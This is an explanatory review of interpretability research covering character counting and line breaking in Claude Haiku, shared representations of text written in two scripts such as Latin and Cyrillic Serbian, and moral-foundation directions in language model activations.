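In principle, a single head could count. It would give every token since the last newline a small weight α and put the remaining weight on the newline itself. If the newline contributes nothing and a token of length ℓ contributes ℓ times a fixed vector v, the output after j tokens is

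α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ) v.

With α = 0.05, tokens of 4, 6, 3 and 5 characters give 0.9v, which represents 18 characters. This design fails after 20 tokens, when no weight is left for the newline.

Haiku uses several attention heads to count characters, and each is less exact. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and its output then favours counts of 5 to 20. Later it spreads its attention over the most recent four to eight tokens, and its output favours a count of about 40, roughly eight tokens of five characters each. The output shifts towards 10 to 35 if those tokens are short and above 40 if they are long. Other heads shift their attention away from the newline at other points. Together, five first-layer heads estimated the count with an R² of 0.93, meaning that the estimate explained 93 per cent of the variation in the true count. Using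 eleven heads from the first two layers raised this to 0.97, because the second-layer heads refine the first estimate.

### A curve in six dimensions

After the second layer, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Such a probe can succeed whether the model stores the count along a straight line or along a curve that advances steadily in one direction while bending in others. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found the principal components of the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variation. Along the first three, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix.

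The researchers had first noticed the count through sparse features, 10 million of which they obtained with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these respond to the position in the line. At the word "called" in the aluminum example, two are active, one covering counts from about 35 to 55 and the other from about 45 to 65. As a line gets longer, each feature becomes active and then fades as the next becomes active. The two or three active at any moment are together enough to locate the count, and all ten reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular place.

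The features for larger counts cover wider ranges, so the model distinguishes 10 from 15 better than 110 from 115, much as large numbers crowd together on an approximately logarithmic scale. Probes trained to estimate the count after the second layer were typically off by 5 characters, too large an error to determine reliably whether a nine-character word fits into eight spaces. The representation becomes more precise over the next layers.

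The ten features are not ten separate parts of the model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that sparse autoencoders often break a curve into a mix of features, some covering a short stretch and others contributing to much of the curve. In Haiku, however, dictionaries of different sizes produced features with similar ranges, which makes the division less likely to be an accident of the method. Some features did split further. For example, of three that respond to counts of about 20 to 45, one is active at all line widths, one mainly on wide lines and one mainly near the end of the line.

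### Why the curve ripples

Storing the count on a straight line would take only one dimension, but it would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. If each count is a distance δ from the next, then 150 is 149δ away from 1, so a δ large enough to distinguish 42 from 43 despite noise requires some very long vectors. The network also rescales activations to a similar length between steps, which removes much of the benefit of long vectors.

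A curve in a few dimensions gives nearby counts similar vectors, and its bends keep distant counts apart. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would separate them more clearly but take 150 dimensions. It would also make 42 no more similar to 43 than to 140, so a slight error in the count would change the representation completely.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with points on a closed loop, which has no ends to complicate the calculation. Each point should be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. With 150 points this is possible in 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps only the slowest waves around the loop, which are a constant and the sines and cosines that complete one and two cycles. If the five have equal strength and all vectors have length 1, the similarity of two points m places apart is their dot product,

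s(m) = (1 + 2 cos(2.4° × m) + 2 cos(4.8° × m)) / 5.

The similarity falls from 1 at m = 0 to 0 at m = 30 and about −0.25 at m = 44. It then rises to 0 at m = 60 and 0.2 at m = 75, which is on the opposite side of the loop. Five dimensions are too few to keep all the distant points perpendicular, so some point partly away from each other and others partly towards each other. The researchers found the same alternation in the similarity between counts in Haiku. In a three-dimensional picture, it appears as ripples in the curve.

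The ripples improve precision by separating neighbouring points, which in this example are 1.4 times as far apart as they would be on a plain circle with vectors of the same length. Adding a wave with three cycles would separate them further but require two more dimensions. In a simulation that did not assume any waves, 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions also settled into a rippled loop when each attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others.

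These models show that ripples are an efficient arrangement, but they don't establish that efficiency is why training produced them. Haiku's representations of character counts lie on an open curve with uneven spacing, and pure waves describe the curve slightly less well than its principal components do. Karkada and colleagues derive similar ripples from how often words occur together, but their derivation does not directly cover character counts, which are not words.

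### Comparing the count with the line width

A curve also makes it easier to detect the end of a line. Haiku stores the width of each earlier line on another curve, at the newline that ends the line. To compare this width with the current count, an attention head multiplies the activation for each by a matrix and takes the dot product of the results. The larger the dot product, the more weight the head puts on the newline.

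If the model stored both quantities on straight lines, the dot product would simply multiply them. For a width of 50, a count of 42 would give 2,100 and a count of 50 would give 2,500. The result rises steadily, and nothing marks the approach of the limit. On a circle, the matrices can rotate the count forward by ε characters before the comparison. If each character is a step of ω degrees, the dot product for count i and width k is

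cos(ω(k − i − ε)).

This value is largest when ε characters remain, whatever the width. With ε = 8, it peaks at a count of 42 for a width of 50 and at a count of 72 for a width of 80. The peak is broad on a single slow circle. If ω is 2.4 degrees, the value is still 0.88 when 20 characters remain. With the five waves of the earlier example, it is 0.76 at the same point, so ripples make this comparison more precise too.

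Haiku has heads that work this way. Before the matrices act, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means that they point the same way. Gurnee and colleagues found that after the matrices act in one of these boundary heads, the similarity rises to nearly 1 and each count matches a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

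The output of one boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain in a line. The head that the researchers examined first gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain. Two other heads in the same layer use different offsets, so their outputs change most where the first head's output does not. The sum of the three outputs traces a curve, mostly in two dimensions, on which the positions for each number of remaining characters are distinct and evenly spaced.

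### Testing whether the next word fits

Near the end of the network, the model combines the number of characters left on the line with the length of the word it is about to predict. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions, much like the two numbers Qwen compares in Hindupur and colleagues' experiments. A flat boundary can therefore separate the words that fit from those that don't. The word "aluminum", which is one character too long, should fall just past this boundary, on the side where the model breaks the line.

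The researchers located this boundary using average activations, then tested it on real text. In 91 per cent of random pairings, a place with a line break scored higher than a place without one. Some errors come from words the model predicted incorrectly. The boundary also does not account for complications such as words made of several tokens, and the researchers do not explain how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate.

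### Removing, replacing and misleading the count

To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the main directions representing the count from the activations in one early layer. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

They then changed the count itself in the aluminum example by subtracting the average activation for a count of 42 and adding the average for another count. They did this in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens of the line, and adjusted the earlier token to match. Replacing only the part in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Replacing the number of remaining characters in a similar way also changed the prediction. These substitutions are good evidence of causal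 influence, although the researchers report them for only one sentence.

Adding certain character sequences to the text can disrupt the count, without any access to the model's activations. One such sequence is @@, which in diffs, a format programmers use to record changes to a file, can come before the text whose length matters. Several of Haiku's counting heads attend to @@ as they normally would to a newline. The model originally gave the newline in the aluminum passage a probability of 79 per cent. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the passage and kept the line's length the same, the model no longer reliably predicted the newline.

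As a control, the researchers tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately, and it usually remained the most likely token. The few with a large effect were mostly programming symbols, such as >> and }}, and many of these also drew the counting heads' attention away from the newline. The @@ sequence also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Its answers were consistent with counting only from the @@ onwards.

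### Which models learn to count

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested whether models with public parameters can do the same. The researchers broke 1,000 web documents into lines of up to 150 characters and recorded how often a model's most likely next token at the end of a line contained a newline.

| Models | Newlines predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | 12.3–19.7 |
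| Pythia 160M | 36.1 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B and larger | 60.7–67.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 63.9–75.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 71.1–78.1 |

Size matters within the Pythia and Qwen3 families, but it does not explain why the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, does far worse than a Pythia model with 410 million. T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to how much text with fixed-width lines was in each model's training data. This is plausible, but the families also differ in their tokenizers and other details. Training the same model twice, once on the original text and once with the broken lines rejoined, would separate these causes. The score counts only the places where a line should end, so it would not penalise a model for predicting newlines too often elsewhere.

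The stronger models also arrange the character count on a smooth curve, and in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B individual features peak in the middle of the line. But the count was easiest to read between layers 3 and 18, later than in Haiku, and three principal components usually captured at least 94 per cent of the variation. In three of the models, the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters in the plane of the first two components. All the test lines were about 150 characters wide, and the slowest wave along any smooth curve tends to match the range tested, so this result does not show that the models have a built-in line width. T-Tech did not intervene on the activations, so whether these models use their curves remains untested.

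### The convention and the general solution

The same heads in Haiku compare the count with whatever width the earlier lines suggest, so no particular width seems to be fixed in the model. Gurnee and colleagues report that the comparison also works with separators other than the newline character, such as double newlines and vertical bars. If people broke lines at 60 characters instead of 80, the model would probably learn much the same mechanism.

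The mechanism depends more on the practice of limiting lines by character count. In most printed books, an "m" is wider than an "i", and the limit is a distance on the page. A model that learned from such lines would do better to add up letter widths than to count characters. It could still store the total on a rippled curve, because any quantity with many values involves the same compromise between precision and number of dimensions.

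Haiku uses similar curves for the rows and columns of tables. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) found less regular patterns in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. Average activations varied mainly along one direction for table columns, two or three for levels of indentation in code, and four or five for the size of numbers in web text, grouped by powers of ten. The number groups were in no clear order. The depth of nested brackets also seemed to lie on a line, but in Gemma 2 2B the averages for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical, so the line may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them.

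Some attention heads in Qwen3 4B strongly rearranged the levels of indentation while largely keeping their order, as Haiku's boundary heads do with counts, but the Gemma models showed much less of this. Models also do not seem to reuse one scale for everything that has an order, since *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found that digits, months and size adjectives each had their own subspace in a large language model. A low-dimensional curve is therefore a common way to store an ordered quantity, but its shape and use depend on the quantity and the model.

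The effect of @@ is the part of Haiku's counting most closely tied to a particular notation. If programmers had chosen %% instead of @@ in diffs, inserting %% should disrupt the line break, and @@ should have no more effect than most other character pairs.

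## One language written in two scripts

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. *A Survey of Resources and Methods for Natural Language Processing of Serbian* (2023) reports about 12 million speakers and describes Serbian as the only European language that formally has two alphabets and whose speakers use both. "Ovo je srpska rečenica" and "Ово је српска реченица" are the same sentence ("This is a Serbian sentence"), and a program can convert text from one script to the other almost perfectly. But in the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 models, the two versions of this sentence share no tokens. Researchers can therefore use Serbian to change the notation while keeping the meaning fixed.

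### The same sentence in two alphabets

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, tested five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The data consisted of 30 triplets, each with a sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian alphabets. For each sentence, Karne used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features to list the features that were active at the last token, in three or four layers per model. The overlap between two lists, F₁ and F₂, is their Jaccard similarity,

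J = |F₁ ∩ F₂| / |F₁ ∪ F₂|,

which is the number of features active for both sentences divided by the number active for at least one. If each sentence activates 100 features and 73 of them are the same, there are 127 different features in total and J is 0.57. The table shows the average overlap for all five models and for the smallest and largest.

| Pair of sentences | All models | 270M | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
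| Same sentence, different alphabets | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same alphabet | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different alphabets | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, different alphabets | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

On average, changing the alphabet altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did, but this varied with model size. Changing the alphabet had more effect than rewording in the smallest model, about the same effect in the 1B model, and less effect from 4B upwards. In the smallest model, the same sentence in two alphabets had only 0.08 more overlap than unrelated sentences, compared with 0.44 more in the largest. Larger models therefore seem to learn to ignore the alphabet better.

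Karne argues against the explanation that the model memorised texts that exist in both alphabets. A sentence in one alphabet and its paraphrase in the other rarely occur together, yet their overlap was well above that of unrelated sentences. Memorisation is therefore unlikely, but the model could still have learned which Latin and Cyrillic words correspond.

The experiment used a small sample of thirty triplets and covered only one language and one family of models. It also looked only at the last token of each sentence. If the sentences end in full stops, that token is the same in both alphabets, which would raise the overlap for every pair, including the unrelated ones. Karne did not intervene on the shared features, so the experiment does not show that the models use them to understand the sentences.

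### Features for meaning and features for a language

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They looked for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features that are active mainly on one language. For each unit, they measured how often it was active in each language and calculated the entropy of these rates,

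H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ,

where pₗ is the share of language l after scaling the rates to add up to 1. A unit active only on Hindi has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on ten languages has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. The researchers kept units with low entropy. They made one selection for text in its native script and another for the same text in Latin letters, a conversion called romanization.

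The overlap between the two selections was about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B, whereas shuffling the words of each sentence left an overlap of about 0.60. Units for romanized text also had almost no overlap with units for English, so the models did not simply treat romanized Hindi as English.

The two studies measured different things. A feature that is active whenever a text mentions tigers, in any language, counts towards Karne's overlap, but its high entropy excludes it from Verma and colleagues' selection. Their result is therefore about how a model represents which language it is processing, and is weak evidence about how it represents meaning. Their method could have found many units that respond to Hindi in either script, but it found few. Serbian may have more such units, since unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets overlapped more than unrelated Serbian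 and English sentences did.

The kind of romanization may also matter. Serbian has a standard Latin spelling, whereas Verma and colleagues used software to romanize their texts. For Hindi, even removing the accents from the romanized text changed most of the selected units. Llama 3 8B understood some of the romanized texts poorly. Its English translations from Russian scored 0.67 for similarity to a reference translation when the Russian was romanized and 0.75 when it was in Cyrillic. For Urdu, the scores were 0.19 for romanized text and 0.68 for the native script. Poor comprehension could explain the low overlap for Urdu, but probably not for Russian.

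Verma and colleagues also set some units to their average activity on English text while the models processed Hindi. When they did this to the units specific to native-script Hindi, Llama 3.2 1B often switched to English. Doing the same to the units common to both scripts raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 5 per cent. In Gemma 2 2B, however, changing the common units more than doubled perplexity, so units that do not depend on script can still depend on language.

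### Changing the script with a single direction

A model that ignores script when it represents meaning still has to choose a script when it writes. This choice is easiest to study in speech recognition, because the input is sound and has no script. In *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognition models. They obtained a steering direction by prompting Whisper to transcribe recordings in one script and then in the other, and added this direction at every layer of the part of the model that writes the text.

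Transcriptions were scored from 0 to 1 by how closely their characters matched the correct text. Without prompting or steering, Whisper large-v2 scored 0.30 for Serbian in Cyrillic, because it often wrote Latin letters. A Cyrillic prompt raised the score to 0.77, and steering raised it to 0.94. In the smallest Whisper model, prompting hardly helped, but steering raised the score from 0.10 to 0.54. A steering direction computed from a single recording worked almost as well as one computed from ten.

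Steering also produced unusual combinations, such as Italian in Cyrillic, with a score of 0.43. The direction for Latin script found in Serbian worked for Hindi (0.69) and Russian (0.67), but much less well for Korean (0.20). The new spellings tended to follow pronunciation, so Whisper was not just replacing letters one by one. For example, Modern Greek has several spellings for the vowel "i", and the steered model wrote them all as "i", while a standard conversion program kept them distinct.

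Text models have a similar direction. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji et al., 2026) computed it from Hindi and Arabic sentences written in both their native scripts and Latin letters. Adding it to a model's activations changed the script of the answer while largely preserving the meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could barely identify the script in early layers but was almost perfect in later ones. The early result is surprising because the two scripts use different tokens. In Aya Expanse 8B, the probe was accurate at most layers.

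The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. They gave 70 Hindi prompts in Latin letters to Llama 3.1 8B and replaced the output of five late heads with the same heads' output on those prompts in Devanagari, the usual script of Hindi. When they did this for every generated token, all the answers came out in Devanagari. Replacing only the top three heads, or five random ones, changed none. Switching from Devanagari to Latin worked 77 per cent of the time. Turning off the top ten heads changed 20 per cent of Devanagari answers to Latin letters but never did the reverse, which suggests that Latin is the default. Heads found using Hindi or Arabic also controlled the script in most of the other languages tested, which included Russian, Greek and Japanese.

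### Passing through Latin letters and English

Latin letters can appear inside a model even when neither its input nor its output contains any. Researchers detect them with the logit lens, which uses the model's final step to score possible next tokens from an earlier layer's activation. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B to rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari. Before the Devanagari characters appeared, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", pieces of the romanized word "kaduva".

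Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, had found the same effect when models translated, repeated or filled in words. It occurred in six of the seven languages they measured, but not in Chinese. At any one layer of Gemma 2 9B, romanized pieces appeared in at most about 20 per cent of cases for the last token of a translated word, and at most about 1 per cent for the first.

The logit lens can only translate an activation into tokens from the model's vocabulary, so an activation that represents the sound of a word might show up as Latin letters even if the model isn't using spelling. Some tokenizers also split other scripts into fragments of characters that the lens cannot display legibly. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore treat these readings as evidence of what can be decoded from the activations, not of what causes the model's answer.

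Saji and colleagues' patching experiment is better evidence that different scripts lead to a common meaning. They took the activation of a Hindi word from one translation prompt and inserted it into another that asked for a translation into Italian. The model then tended to give the Italian translation of the Hindi word, with nearly the same probabilities whether the word had been written in Devanagari or Latin letters.

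Models also pass through English words when writing in other languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared first as four models wrote sentences in several languages. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41 per cent in Aya-23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages. The effect was strongest for nouns and verbs. Steering a model towards a topic also generally worked best with directions computed from English, even when the output was in another language, so the effect is not just a product of the lens.

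This preference for English probably reflects how much of the training text is English. Gurgurov and colleagues cite earlier work in which Japanese models switched between English and Japanese depending on the target language. A model trained mostly on Chinese text might therefore have a different default language and script.

### When the script still affects the answer

The amount of text in each script seems to matter a lot. In *TUMLU*, Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues (2025) gave models the same school exam questions in two scripts and compared the results with word counts from FineWeb 2, a large collection of web text.

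| Language and script | Words in FineWeb 2 (millions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | Qwen2.5 72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimean Tatar, Latin | 21 | 80.0 | 61.8 |
| Crimean Tatar, Cyrillic | 2 | 66.1 | 47.6 |
| Kazakh, Cyrillic | 1,837 | 82.7 | 64.3 |
| Kazakh, Latin | 0 | 78.0 | 54.1 |
| Uzbek, Latin | 617 | 68.6 | 50.4 |
| Uzbek, Cyrillic | 492 | 67.9 | 51.1 |

For Uzbek, which has plenty of text in both scripts, the difference was less than one percentage point. But the counts do not predict the size of the other gaps. The collection has no Kazakh text in Latin letters, yet Claude lost only 4.7 points on it, perhaps because it had learned from related languages such as Turkish. On Uyghur, Llama 3.1 70B did better in Latin letters than in the far more common Arabic script.

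*One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing models trained from scratch on romanized text with models trained on the same languages in their native scripts. The romanized models scored 1.3 per cent lower on average with one conversion program and 0.5 per cent lower with another. The choice of script therefore has little effect on what such a model can learn, as long as the model is trained on that script.

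Most existing models have been trained on much less text in romanized Indian languages than in the native scripts. In *Script Gap* (2025), five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on health messages in Latin letters than on the same messages in native scripts. Irregular spelling adds to the difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) attributes worse translations from romanized Urdu partly to its lack of a standard spelling.

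Punjabi has three scripts in active use. Singh, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Not Truly Multilingual*, asked ten models the same questions about images in all three. Each model's accuracy was 4 to 16 points higher in its best script than in its worst. GPT-4o answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly in its best script, but only 78 per cent correctly in all three scripts. If its errors in the three scripts had been independent, that 78 per cent would have been about 68 per cent, so its answers were still considerably consistent across scripts.

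Models also have more trouble with a converted text when the conversion loses information. *CyrillicQA* (Thureck and Rüdian, 2026) respelled 790 English questions by sound, first in the phonetic alphabet that linguists use and then in Cyrillic. GPT-5.2 answered 91.1 per cent of the originals correctly, 90.5 per cent of the phonetic versions and 82.9 per cent of the Cyrillic ones. The phonetic text took almost one token per character, so splitting words into small pieces did little harm by itself. The Cyrillic version merged some English sounds, turning "myths" into something like "mits", but the phonetic version may also have been easier because its alphabet shares many letters with English. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The test is public, and GPT-5.2 may have seen it in training.

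Hindi and Urdu are close as spoken languages but differ in some vocabulary as well as in script, so they make a less controlled comparison than Serbian. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) trained models to judge translations and compared their scores with human ratings. A model trained on Hindi judged Urdu translations about as well as one trained on Urdu, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.40. For Hindi translations, the correlation fell from 0.58 with the Hindi-trained model to 0.48 with the Urdu-trained one. The paper suggests differences in vocabulary or in the quality of the ratings as possible reasons.

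Errors in Urdu output suggest that a model can identify a word correctly and still choose the wrong script. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that three dictation systems wrote most of 20 spoken Urdu clips in Devanagari, and one system did so even when the user had selected Urdu. In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), DeepSeek sometimes replaced a sign in the middle of an Urdu word with the Devanagari sign for the same sound.

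Larger models thus seem to stop using the script when they were trained on enough text in both scripts and converting between them preserves the words. They need the script again when they write, which fits the late heads that Gurgurov and colleagues found. The task also affects how long the notation is useful. A Serbian sentence means the same in either alphabet, so its letters are of little use once the model has identified the words, whereas decimal digits remain useful throughout an addition.

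## Moral categories

Researchers who look for moral categories inside a model have to supply the categories themselves. Unlike the digits of a numeral or the alphabet of a Serbian sentence, these are not visible in the text. A sentence about a broken promise, for example, does not show which category of wrong it describes. Most researchers take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five or six kinds.

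### The foundations and a rival theory

According to the theory, moral judgment draws on several evolved intuitions, called foundations. Care responds to suffering, fairness to cheating and injustice, loyalty to betrayal of one's group, authority to disrespect for leaders and traditions, and sanctity to impurity and degradation. Some versions add liberty, which responds to oppression. Care, fairness and, where included, liberty protect individuals, so the theory calls them individualizing foundations. Loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together, so it calls them binding foundations. According to earlier research summarised in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026), nearly everyone endorses the individualizing foundations, while the binding ones have more support among religious people, conservatives and members of collectivist cultures.

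If the moral foundations are innate, they are not conventions in the way base ten is. The list of foundations depends more on psychologists' choices, since they added liberty later and a recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

The main rival view, the theory of dyadic morality by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, holds that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm. On this view, someone who condemns the desecration of a grave sees a victim, perhaps the family or the dead person. If the theory is right, a model that learned from human text might have one moral direction instead of five.

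### Directions from short scenarios

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five foundations in 14 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were the same models after further training to follow instructions.

The researchers started from a standard set of one-sentence scenarios, used GPT-5 mini to expand it to more than 200 per foundation, and had experts review the results. In one scenario about care, a teenager laughs loudly as a person fumbles with groceries. A sixth set described breaches of social norms that are odd but not immoral. For each foundation and layer, the direction is

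v = average activation for the foundation's scenarios − average activation for the social-norm scenarios,

rescaled to length 1. To test these directions on ordinary language, Yu and colleagues ran Reddit posts through the models. Human annotators had already labelled the posts by foundation, and the researchers used those labels only to group the results. A post with activation h gets the score v · h. The separation between posts about a foundation and non-moral posts is

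W₁ / σ,

where W₁ is the average distance that the scores of one group would have to move to match the other group's, and σ is the spread within the groups.

At the best layer, this separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across all 35 combinations of base model and foundation. The models therefore acquire these directions from ordinary text, before any training in how to behave. However, the separation is modest. In the median base model, a post about authority, the easiest foundation to detect, outscored a non-moral post about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For loyalty, the hardest, the figure was about 56 per cent. Choosing the best layer using the same posts also inflates these figures somewhat.

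Further training changed the directions unevenly. It raised the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, but lowered it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. It had little effect on separation in Llama 3.1 70B. Further training also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. In the 8B model, posts about a foundation wrongly scored lower than non-moral posts at 33 per cent of the layers before this training and at 4 per cent afterwards.

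The differences partly follow the developers' countries. Instruction training made the Chinese Qwen models two to four times less responsive to steering, while it made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B more responsive. But all the Chinese models come from Alibaba, so its training recipe could explain the difference as well as culture could. Among the base models, Qwen2.5 7B had the clearest moral directions.

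To test steering, Yu and colleagues added each direction to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire based on the theory. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose and fell almost in proportion to the strength of the added direction. At the strengths used, accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked.

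This shows that the directions can influence answers, but the researchers scored each direction only on its own foundation. A direction that made the model agree more with moral statements of any kind would also score well. Another experiment is less open to this problem. The researchers steered the models along a direction from authority towards care and gave them a questionnaire from a different theory of values, scoring each answer relative to the model's average. The predicted values rose or fell as expected in 76 per cent of 84 cases, although two of the six measures are averages that include the others. On a single question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models shifted as predicted.

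### Angles between six directions

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined three base models from the OLMo family using six moral foundations, including liberty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 40 pairs of sentences per foundation, each pairing a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones and used its weights, rescaled to length 1, as the foundation's direction.

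A probe for care could be accurate just by detecting moral content in general, so the evidence that a model distinguishes the foundations comes from the angles between the probe directions. The cosine similarity between any two probes should be close to 1 if the model has only one moral direction, and close to 0 if the foundations have nothing in common. In OLMo 2 1B, it averaged 0.26 over the middle and later layers.

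For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammatical errors, tense, number and topic, and their average cosine was 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that these do not. But the non-moral concepts have little to do with one another, while the foundations are all kinds of moral concern. Probes for other related concepts, such as six different sports, might also share a component. Reblitz-Richardson also points out that moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, so the shared component could be emotional rather than moral.

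The table shows the cosines at layer 7 of OLMo 2 1B.

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.264 | 0.221 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.229 |
| Fairness | | 0.236 | 0.294 | 0.292 | 0.195 |
| Liberty | | | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.252 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.329 | 0.242 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.298 |

If the theory's split held in the model, directions within the individualizing group or within the binding group would be more similar than directions from different groups. The average similarity is 0.265 within groups and 0.260 between them, which is hardly a difference. To test the split, Reblitz-Richardson compared it with every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such divisions, so even if the predicted one ranked first, the p-value would be 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In OLMo 2 1B, the predicted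 division never ranked higher than fourth at any layer. The result provides no evidence for the split, but the test is too weak to rule out a small effect.

### Where the two studies agree

Yu and colleagues did not find the split either. They measured how well the models' directions separated posts about one foundation from posts about another. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, although the theory groups it with loyalty and authority. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and loyalty and authority were close in all 14. In the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the separation was 0.07 between loyalty and authority but 0.82 between sanctity and authority.

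In Reblitz-Richardson's study, a clustering procedure put care and sanctity in the same group at 10 of the 16 layers in OLMo 2 1B. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that sanctity was isolated.

The cosines agree much better. In the table, loyalty and authority are the most similar pair, and fairness is closer to authority than to care. Care and sanctity have the lowest average similarity to the other foundations. Their similarity to each other, 0.229, is also below average, as it is at the first and last layers. Clustering must place every item, so care and sanctity may end up together mainly because the other foundations have already joined. So the disagreement probably comes more from the clustering than from the models.

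The implications of the missing split for the theory are less clear. The split describes a pattern among people, in which those who care a lot about loyalty also tend to care about authority and sanctity, whereas the directions are used to compare texts. A story about an unfair boss can resemble a story about a disobedient employee, even if different readers object to each. Yu and colleagues caution that their own results do not directly test the theory as an account of human morality. They also cite research by Mohammad Atari and others in which no single grouping of the foundations held across cultures.

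Their finding of separate directions is also weaker evidence against the harm theory than they suggest. The component the directions share could be perceived harm, and their differences could reflect subject matter such as armies, offices or churches. Neither study measured perceived harm.

### Dilemmas between two foundations

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, with 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. If the model represents such a dilemma as a combination of the two foundations, the dilemma's direction w should lie largely in the plane of their directions. The measure is

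S = ‖projection of w onto the plane‖²,

which is 1 if w lies entirely in the plane and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

S averaged 0.118 at each pair's best layer, compared with 0.044 for planes of foundations the dilemma did not involve. The two relevant foundations contributed about equally. Dilemmas that shared a foundation also had more similar directions (average cosine 0.273) than those that did not (0.196). The model therefore represents some information about which concerns conflict.

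About 88 per cent of the dilemma's direction lies outside the plane. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this remainder as a representation of moral tension itself, but also gives a simpler explanation for much of it, which is that the dilemmas are short narratives while the sentences for single foundations are plain statements. Noise will also contribute, since each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs to determine a direction in 2,048 dimensions.

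### Do the labels create the categories?

The main objection to both studies is that probes trained on a theory's labels will find directions for those labels whether or not the model sorts morality that way. Probes that map weekdays onto a circle have a similar problem, but with moral categories, testing on held-out examples solves only part of it. If someone labeled the same moral sentences by whether the wrongdoer was a man or a woman, a probe would probably do well on new sentences, but that wouldn't show that the model has two kinds of morality.

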